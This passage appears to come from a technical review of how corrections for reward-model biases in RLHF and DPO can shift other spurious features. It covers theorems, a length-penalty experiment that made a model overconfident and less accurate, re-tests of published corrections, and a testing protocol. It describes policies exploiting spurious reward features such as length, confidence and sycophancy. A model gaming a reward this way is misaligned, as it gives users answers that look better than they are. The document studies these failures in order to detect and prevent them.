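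Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when they were built from a different base model than the policy, or when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Other reward benchmarks showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies after RLHF. Developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect similar tuning, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other people's models than for models they had trained themselves.

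### What can happen when a bias is removed

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that corrections for a single bias need to be tested on more than a reward benchmark. They distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed prompts and responses on which a benchmark scores a model, from the policy-induced distribution, the responses that a policy produces after training. Developers usually measure and remove a bias on the audit distribution, but users see responses from the policy-induced distribution.

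Their standard correction works on a reward $r$ and a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and stated confidence. A regression on the audit responses estimates how much weight $g_i$ the reward gives each feature. The correction then subtracts the part due to the target feature:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit responses, the weight on the target feature is now exactly zero and the other weights have not changed. The correction therefore passes any audit of the target feature by construction.

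Lamparth and colleagues test what the mitigation does in practice by comparing the policy trained on $r$ with the one trained on $r'$. They check whether true quality changed and whether any other spurious feature did.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
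| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The table does not include the target feature. A correction that shortens answers without lowering their quality counts as "no effect", although a developer who wanted shorter answers would call it a success. A study should therefore also report the change in the target feature.

### An example with two spurious features

Suppose a reward model adds up scores for length, confidence and quality, and only quality has real value. In the audit responses, the three scores are unrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The regression gives each a weight of 1, and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality.

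In the reference policy's own responses, the features may be related. Let $a$ be the correlation between length and confidence and $b$ the correlation between length and quality, with confidence and quality unrelated. If the features follow bell curves, the optimal policy shifts each feature's mean by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the means are:

| Feature | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the corrected reward | Change |
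|---|---|---|---|
| Length | $1+a+b$ | $a+b$ | $-1$ |
| Confidence | $1+a$ | $1$ | $-a$ |
| Quality | $1+b$ | $1$ | $-b$ |

The outcome depends only on $a$ and $b$, which describe the reference policy.

| $a$ | $b$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
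| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In the third row, shorter answers tend to be more confident, perhaps because they leave out caveats. The original reward for length kept confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. The reward's weight on confidence is 1 before and after, so "substitution" here doesn't mean that the reward now favours confidence more.

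The definition of redirection also counts changes in either direction. If longer answers were more confident, the correction would make the policy less confident, and Lamparth and colleagues would still call that redirection. Reports should give the direction of each change, since a fall in an unwanted feature is usually welcome.

### Why no fixed test can tell these outcomes apart

The example is close to the proof of the paper's main theorem. Lamparth and colleagues hold the audit responses, the reward, the correction, the true quality and $\beta$ fixed, and vary only the reference policy. They find four reference policies that lead to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, respectively. A benchmark uses only the fixed quantities, so it gives the same result in all four cases. Adding more test pairs or features, or knowing the true quality of every audit response,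 would not distinguish the cases.

This proves that such cases exist but does not establish that they are common. The correlation of 0.87 for best-of-N sampling is compatible with the theorem, because a score can be reliable on average and still fail to show whether a particular correction worked.

The proof also holds only if the audit responses differ from the reference policy's own. If the reference policy generated the audit responses and $\beta$ is known, a researcher can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate the trained policy's behaviour, then repeat this with $r'$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy almost never generates.

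Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the reward. Halving every score leaves a benchmark's accuracy unchanged, but training on the halved scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Corrections usually change the scale. In the example, the standard deviation of the reward on the audit responses falls from 1.73 to 1.41, so training at the same $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Some of the difference between the two policies may therefore come from weaker optimisation rather than from removing length.

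The choice of audit responses can matter too. If a reward model's preference for length is a curve instead of a straight line, the estimated length weight depends on how long the audit responses are. In one simulation, this estimate was 1.00 on one audit set and −1.40 on another with shorter responses. Subtracting the length term based on the first estimate lowered true quality by 0.10. Using the second estimate raised true quality by 0.14, because subtracting a negative weight added a reward for length.

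### What would be enough

A second theorem gives a sufficient test. With responses from both trained policies, their true quality and a list of the spurious features, one can compare the averages and look up the outcome in the table. The proof is short because those averages define the outcomes.

True quality and a complete list of spurious features are hard to obtain for natural data. In a planted-bias study, the researcher could plant two correlated spurious features, then correct for only one and measure what happens to the other.

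### How the argument extends to DPO

A DPO policy has no separate reward to correct before training, but Lamparth and colleagues show that its implicit reward can be used instead, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The preference data determines this reward except for a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the reward and the features keeps that constant from affecting the regression. The argument assumes that the policy's probabilities have not moved infinitely far from the reference policy's.

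If a developer subtracts a feature from the implicit reward after training, the impossibility theorem applies to any benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt, including RewardBench. But R-DPO, SamPO and BA-DPO change the loss, and tie training changes the data. These methods produce a new policy without editing an existing reward, so the proof does not cover them directly. Lamparth and colleagues still expect the conclusion to hold. The sufficient test applies to these methods because it needs only the two policies.

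### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps of GRPO, using UltraFeedback prompts and a strong public reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each reward, and ran four seeds for each $\lambda$ value of 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
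|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple-choice questions | unchanged | unchanged |

The AUROC is the chance that a random right answer comes with more confidence than a random wrong one, so at 0.5 the stated confidence would be useless. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects.

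This is harmful substitution by the paper's definitions, but the experiment doesn't show that the added confidence caused the errors. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The penalty may have made answers worse directly, perhaps by making the model less likely to work towards an answer, which would be overcorrection with a small side effect. A weaker penalty might also have shortened answers with a smaller loss of accuracy.

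Sycophancy did not change significantly, although a length penalty could plausibly have increased it. Lamparth and colleagues had analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Correcting for one feature may not measurably change another, even when the two are linked in a model's outputs.

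### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The other is a linear correction from *One Bias After Another*, which Fein and Lamparth co-wrote.

By the usual measure, the curve-fitting method worked. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-N sampling only compares responses to the same prompt. A small example shows how the two can differ:

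| Prompt | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| A | 200 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 1 |

Over all four responses the correlation is exactly zero, yet the shorter response wins for both prompts.

Something like this happened in the re-test. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all ended up preferring shorter ones on AlpacaEval, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. On GSM8K maths problems, all five ended up preferring longer answers. AlpacaEval win rates fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one. The linear correction still improved results for four of the five reward models.

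The same group then surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-learning biases. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-test. Another twelve measured an improvement in the trained policy but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true quality. None had measured confidence in the trained policy's outputs. Many of the corrections may have worked, since the survey shows a lack of evidence rather than failure.

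### Off-target changes under DPO

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, looked for a similar problem after DPO training against gender bias. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one example, parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the question is who would be good at the job. The text gives the answer in one version but not in the ambiguous version, where the right answer is "not answerable".

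The researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into 7,694 preference pairs, each with the right answer as chosen and one of the wrong answers as rejected. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on nine kinds of social bias, such as age, religion and disability. Overall accuracy rose for every kind in every model, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell.

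| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

The Llama model also lost 4.0 points on ambiguous questions about disability and 5.6 on those about sexual orientation.

These results are good evidence that training changed behavior it did not target, but weaker evidence that it increased prejudice. A model gets an ambiguous question wrong whenever it names a person, whether or not its choice fits the stereotype. Half of the training questions rewarded naming a person, so the models may simply have become more likely to name one. Counting how often the wrong answers matched the stereotype would help distinguish between these explanations.

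Paraschou and colleagues also report no repeated runs and no control trained on unrelated pairs in the same format. Their table of ambiguous results for Qwen includes an impossible p-value of 1.611, so the small changes for that model need checking.

### A test protocol

These findings suggest the following procedure for testing a correction.

1. **Choose two reference policies from different model families.** Before training, measure how the target feature correlates with quality and with other spurious features in each policy's responses. In the example, those correlations determined the outcome.

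2. **Optimise, then test the outputs.** Train each reference policy on the biased pairs with and without the correction, and on control pairs with no planted bias. For a corrected reward model, best-of-N sampling is a cheap start, but a short PPO or GRPO run can reveal changes that a choice among 16 samples cannot. Compare checkpoints at similar KL.

3. **Measure the target feature and a list of others.** Fix the list in advance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and formatting belongs there too, given the possible shift from length to Markdown under R-DPO. Report each change separately for different kinds of prompt, because opposite changes can cancel out. With ten independent features and 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so confirm any surprising change with new runs.

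4. **Measure quality in a way that the feature cannot influence.** Questions with an answer key are best. If a judge is necessary, remove the feature first where possible, and don't use a judge with the same criteria as the reward. If quality falls, repeat the test with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If a partial correction improves quality, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality in that policy's responses.

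5. **Reverse the correlation.** Run the three-part accuracy test that Moya and colleagues used on their hotel model. This can expose a dependence that ordinary prompts don't trigger. Do the same for any other feature that changed in step 3.

6. **Report the scale of the reward.** Give the standard deviation of the scores on the same responses before and after the correction. If it changed, run the corrected version again with the scores rescaled to their old spread, so that weaker optimisation can't pass for a weaker bias.

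7. **Repeat everything with several seeds.** If runs vary by 2 points, four seeds per condition still leave an uncertainty of about 3.5 points in the difference between two conditions.

With two reference policies, three training conditions and four seeds, the protocol requires 24 training runs before any partial corrections are added. That is practical for a small model but not for a large one. A developer with less compute should probably cut the number of seeds last, because a difference between single runs is hard to interpret.

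### What the protocol cannot certify

Passing these tests shows that no feature on the list changed by more than the margin of error. The policy may still have learned a behavior that the tests don't measure. An automated search such as BiasScope can suggest more features to add, but the list will never be complete.

The result also applies only to the reference policies and training settings in the test. Testing two reference policies is better than testing one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a third to behave like either. A developer who changes the base model or $\beta$ would need to test again.

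The protocol also cannot determine how much of the preference for a natural feature such as length was justified. Developers can use an answer key to check whether a correction made factual answers less accurate, but there is no answer key for advice and creative writing, where they rely most on human preferences.
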